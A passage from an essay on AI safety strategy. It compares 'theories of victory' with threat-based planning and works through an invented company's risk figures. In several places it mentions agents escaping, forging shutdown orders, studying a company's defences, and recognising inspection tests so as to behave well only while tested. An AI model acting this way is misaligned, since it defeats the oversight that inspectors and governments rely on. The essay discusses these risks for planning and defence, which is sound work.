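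The second premise is that working towards one outcome is easier than avoiding several. Convergence Analysis compares this to chess, where beginners lose games to many opening traps. Learning each trap is hard work, so a beginner may do better to learn the London System, an arrangement of pieces that White can set up against most replies. The essay opens with advice from the world champion José Raúl Capablanca to study the endgame first.

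The analogy shows that a simple plan can save effort, but the London System has known weaknesses. It brings out White's bishop early, which leaves a pawn undefended, and Black can attack that pawn with the queen. A beginner who ignores this may lose the pawn while following the system correctly. Players know this from playing the opening in a huge number of games, whereas nobody has yet tried a theory of victory for AI.

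The comparison with endgames is weaker still. Capablanca thought players could master endings separately from the rest of the game, which is possible because few pieces remain on the board. In AI strategy, people understand the end least. For example, a company can already list its agents' accounts, but nobody knows how a government would confirm that an AI deserves control of nuclear weapons.

Counting the end state as one outcome is also misleading, because a world that is safe from AI has to be safe from takeover, misuse and war, among other things. Planning for that world saves effort only to the extent that single measures deal with several of these threats. Plan A does include such measures. For example, inspecting data centres makes a company less likely to lose control of an AI, and makes it harder for a country to prepare a surprise attack with one or for criminals to train their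 own.

The third premise, about coherence, is that a measure against one threat can undermine a measure against another, and that people may pursue incompatible ends without realising it. Delaney and colleagues give the example of increasing America's lead over China, which looks less valuable to anyone whose vision depends on a balance of power between countries. Two researchers working on "AI safety" could therefore cancel out each other's efforts.

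This is the most convincing of the three premises, but having a theory of victory doesn't by itself make people agree on one. Convergence Analysis encourages organisations to state their theories openly so that others can see where they conflict. When nobody can choose between theories, it recommends measures that support several, such as raising public awareness of the risks.

### Three possible endings

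Convergence Analysis applies its criteria to three theories of victory without choosing one. The criteria require an end state that keeps the risk negligible for a very long time and leaves humanity free to change course. They also require a plausible strategy that people can act on, which rules out "an unforeseen technical barrier stops AI".

| Theory | How it would bring safety | Main difficulty |
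|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | An international agreement stops AI development beyond a certain point | Every capable country and company has to comply |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with it, enforces safety on everyone | A mistake in its design might be permanent |
| Defensive acceleration | Governments and companies develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology | Nobody can always tell in advance which is which |

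Comparing the first two shows why planners need to know how a plan could fail. The leviathan and a moratorium should be compared by their chances of success. Convergence Analysis instead says the leviathan isn't worth it if the first such AI is more likely to have dangerous goals than a moratorium is to succeed. If the AI has a 40% chance of having dangerous goals and a moratorium has a 30% chance of success, this rule rejects the leviathan even though it has a 60% chance of working.

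The better choice depends on what happens after a moratorium fails. If failure always led to catastrophe, the leviathan would be safer, with a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 70%. But perhaps after a failed moratorium, somebody would build the same AI with the same 40% chance of dangerous goals. Trying the moratorium first would then reduce the chance of catastrophe to 28% (0.7 × 0.4), leaving aside every other danger. A planner who looked only at the desired outcome would have no reason to map what happens after a moratorium fails.

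### The case for starting with threats

People can support an attractive goal without noticing that nobody has worked out how to reach it or what would come next. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of a call for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI". A supporter who tried to write down the events in order might find there was no plan. The essay also quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead if it beat China to AGI. It might sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and these would lead to very different worlds.

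A goal can also make terrible steps look acceptable. Convergence Analysis recounts that Bertrand Russell, soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, wanted an international authority to control all nuclear weapons. He thought America could use its temporary monopoly to insist that other countries disarm, and fight "one or two wars" if necessary. Albert Einstein considered preventive war but rejected it, warning that even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. Listing the harms first makes it harder to treat such a war as a minor step toward peace.

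Another argument for starting from threats is that people who disagree about what a good future looks like can still agree on what to prevent. Visions of the future carry values, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how these visions shape funding and regulation. Some people want superintelligence by 2040 and others never want it, but neither group wants a stolen model to cause a million deaths. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a consensus statement in Beijing on "red lines" for AI, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists in its references.

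Agreement on which harms to prevent is useful but often shallow. Scientists can sign a statement against dangerous AI without deciding who should inspect the data centres or what happens to a country that refuses. People who agree on a harm may also disagree about how likely it is, and therefore how much to give up to prevent it. Still, limited agreement can be enough for a first step. For example, two governments that want opposite futures could open a hotline for reporting escaped models.

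Starting with threats also gives people something to do immediately. The head of infrastructure can close unused agent accounts by 1 March without knowing whether the world will choose a moratorium. In its strategy notes, BlueDot Impact thought a theory of victory was similar to the strategy it wanted, "although maybe less action-oriented". Some theories of victory do help people decide what to do, though. While writing their scenario, the AI Futures team realised that an agreement between America and China would need inspection technology that didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their view of what governments should do first.

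Critics also object that the idea of a theory of victory comes from war. Generals can study centuries of battles to learn what works, but nobody has ever made advanced AI safe. Defenders can reply that nuclear weapons are a precedent, because scientists and politicians proposed both an international ban and an American monopoly within a few years of the first bombs.

The precedent shows that people can think of such theories early, but it doesn't show that the theories work, because governments carried out neither proposal. The world has relied on deterrence instead. Convergence Analysis says that deterrence doesn't provide lasting safety, because it depends on nuclear powers behaving rationally. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A strategist who had rejected everything short of permanent safety might have neglected the treaties and precautions that helped the world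 avoid nuclear war in those decades.

### BlueDot Impact's milestones

BlueDot Impact has tried both approaches. After its analysis of individual threats became unwieldy, the team divided the route to a good future into five milestones:

1. People can control or align very capable AI.
2. Developers deploy only AI that meets this standard.
3. Those who deploy it don't use it to dominate everyone else.
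4. Most people keep meaningful power as AI automates the economy.
5. People live in abundance and use AI to deal with the remaining problems.

BlueDot found that this gave clearer direction than the threat analysis had. Different groups could each take responsibility for one milestone. For example, a technical laboratory might work on the first while diplomats work on the second.

The problems don't necessarily arrive in the order listed. Someone might use AI to seize power while developers were still negotiating about deployment, so the third problem could arrive during the second milestone. Economic disruption could also cause this. Other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, span all the milestones.

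The milestones also led BlueDot to five directions that would help at several stages: buying time, building wisdom, training people, gaining political influence, and learning from small mistakes before they become catastrophic. These are broader than the small fixes that came out of the threat analysis. But "building wisdom" is no easier to assign to someone than giving people a sense of purpose. The milestones seem to have helped BlueDot decide what mattered, but most of the work of turning those priorities into actions remained.

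BlueDot tried the milestones after it had already spent time on the threats, and that experience may have made them easier to write.

### Combining the two

The approaches fit together because each supplies what the other lacks. Threat models give the conditions that a good end state has to satisfy. The end state helps people choose between interventions and notice which ones conflict. A planner can combine them in five stages:

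1. Describe the end state in terms that an outsider could check.
2. Go through the known threat models and add whatever the end state needs in order to block each pathway.
3. Work back to milestones, with somebody responsible for each.
4. Write out the plan as a sequence of events. After each event, ask what happens next and who would gain by breaking the plan.
5. Return to the list of interventions. Give priority to those that the milestones need, and mark any that get in the way.

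The second stage can change the goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a global halt, wants countries to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) checks this plan against four threats. MIRI argues that the halt would keep companies from building superintelligence they couldn't steer, and that the monitoring would also help against misuse. For war and authoritarian rule, it claims a benefit only if countries build the switch together. The description of the end state should include that condition, because a switch controlled by one government could make both dangers worse.

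The fourth stage is scenario scrutiny, as AI Futures Project calls it. The group asks whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that the author hasn't overlooked an obvious move that would benefit someone in the story. For instance, a country that signs a treaty may still look for ways to break out of it. This check works best when the planner doesn't assume that leaders are always rational, since a president might break a treaty out of pride. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds questions about what a strategy requires before it can start and whether people could switch to a different one later.

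At the invented company, the directors might start from this outcome: "In ten years, every company with a model as capable as ours has passed an outside inspection, and governments can switch off an escaped copy anywhere within seven days." Working backward, they would need agreements with foreign governments, and before that a duty desk that works at home. They would also need inspectors with a reliable test for harmful aims, which somebody has to develop first.

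This plan draws attention to companies that the fault tree left out. Suppose the invented company is one of five similar companies, each with an independent 0.4% chance of causing a million deaths over the ten years, so the total risk is about 2%. If its directors spent their whole budget on their own two routes and made the company perfectly safe, the total risk would still be about 1.6%, or four fifths of what it was.

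The end state also exposes a conflict between secrecy and inspection. The company had a reason to keep some of its defences secret, so that its agents couldn't study them, but inspectors can't approve defences they know nothing about. The company could resolve this by showing inspectors the full list on paper, away from any computer that an agent can read.

Finally, managers can use the plan to specify when they could relax the restrictions on access, for example after inspectors have planted harmful aims in 200 agents and the company's tests have caught every one. The threat model only shows that agents should be kept away from the main systems.

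Working through the threat model reveals different problems. A company could pass its inspection because its agent recognised the test and behaved well, so the directors would have to specify that inspectors use tests the agents can't identify. The power to switch off computers anywhere is also a new danger. An escaped agent could forge an order to shut down the machines searching for it, or a government could use the power against its opponents. The end state therefore needs a way to authenticate orders and a court that can overturn them.

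The plan also leaves out what could go wrong before it succeeds. A thief could steal the model in the second year even with every milestone on schedule. The plan would not have led the directors to consider the persuaded employee or a hacking test that spills over into the real internet. They have to deal with those pathways now, whichever future they are aiming for.

### Checking a plan against several futures

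A plan that works in one imagined future may fail in another. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that planners who use a single scenario tend to anchor on it, and their first estimate distorts all later ones. A vivid story makes this worse. The AI Futures Project says anchoring is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and tries to reduce it by writing many scenarios with different starting points.

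Scenario planning deals with the problem by testing a strategy in several futures without first deciding which is most likely. The planner picks a few important uncertainties and combines their possible values. In its essay on the method, Convergence Analysis combines three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty for making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because the best answer to one question can depend on the answer to the other. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive later, but if safety turned out to be easy, they might prefer to get AGI's benefits sooner.

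The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations from five uncertainties, so they looked at each uncertainty separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties, with more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the results to four scenarios. The scenarios describe what experts expect, so they may leave out a future that few experts take seriously.

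Governments generally work with only a few scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, has five, based on six uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out new British government policy so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. CFG's *AI Preparedness* goes further and selects twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five of its scenarios.

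Choosing only measures that work in every future rules out those that are essential in one future and wasteful in the rest. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that the preferred strategy changes with the circumstances. International cooperation on developing AI does best when there is plenty of time and safety is fairly easy. A global moratorium may be necessary if safety is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is also the least feasible option. Convergence Analysis therefore expects a good theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, one for each kind of future.

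Some measures can still start now. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of their nine visions. In the running example, it would help close both routes without committing the directors to a particular end state.

The directors can also use scenarios for the choice they faced earlier, between closing route one and halving failures of containment. They didn't know how likely theft was, or whether an escaped agent would be harder to contain than a stolen copy. Combining these two uncertainties gives four futures, with the following risks of a million deaths:

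| Future | Route one closed | Containment failures halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of theft, both equally hard to contain | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| 2% chance of theft, both equally hard to contain | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 10% chance of theft, agent harder to contain | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 2% chance of theft, agent harder to contain | 0.02% | 0.17% |

Closing route one is better than halving containment failures in three of the four futures. In the fourth, it leaves only 0.05 percentage points more risk, whereas halving containment failures could leave 0.15 points more than closing route one. Directors who can't say which future is most likely would have a good reason to close route one.

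But the grid leaves out a third uncertainty, whether the diagram is missing routes. In the earlier calculation that allowed for missing routes, closing route one left about 0.25 percentage points more risk than better containment did. If the directors take the possibility of missing routes seriously, better containment is the more cautious option.
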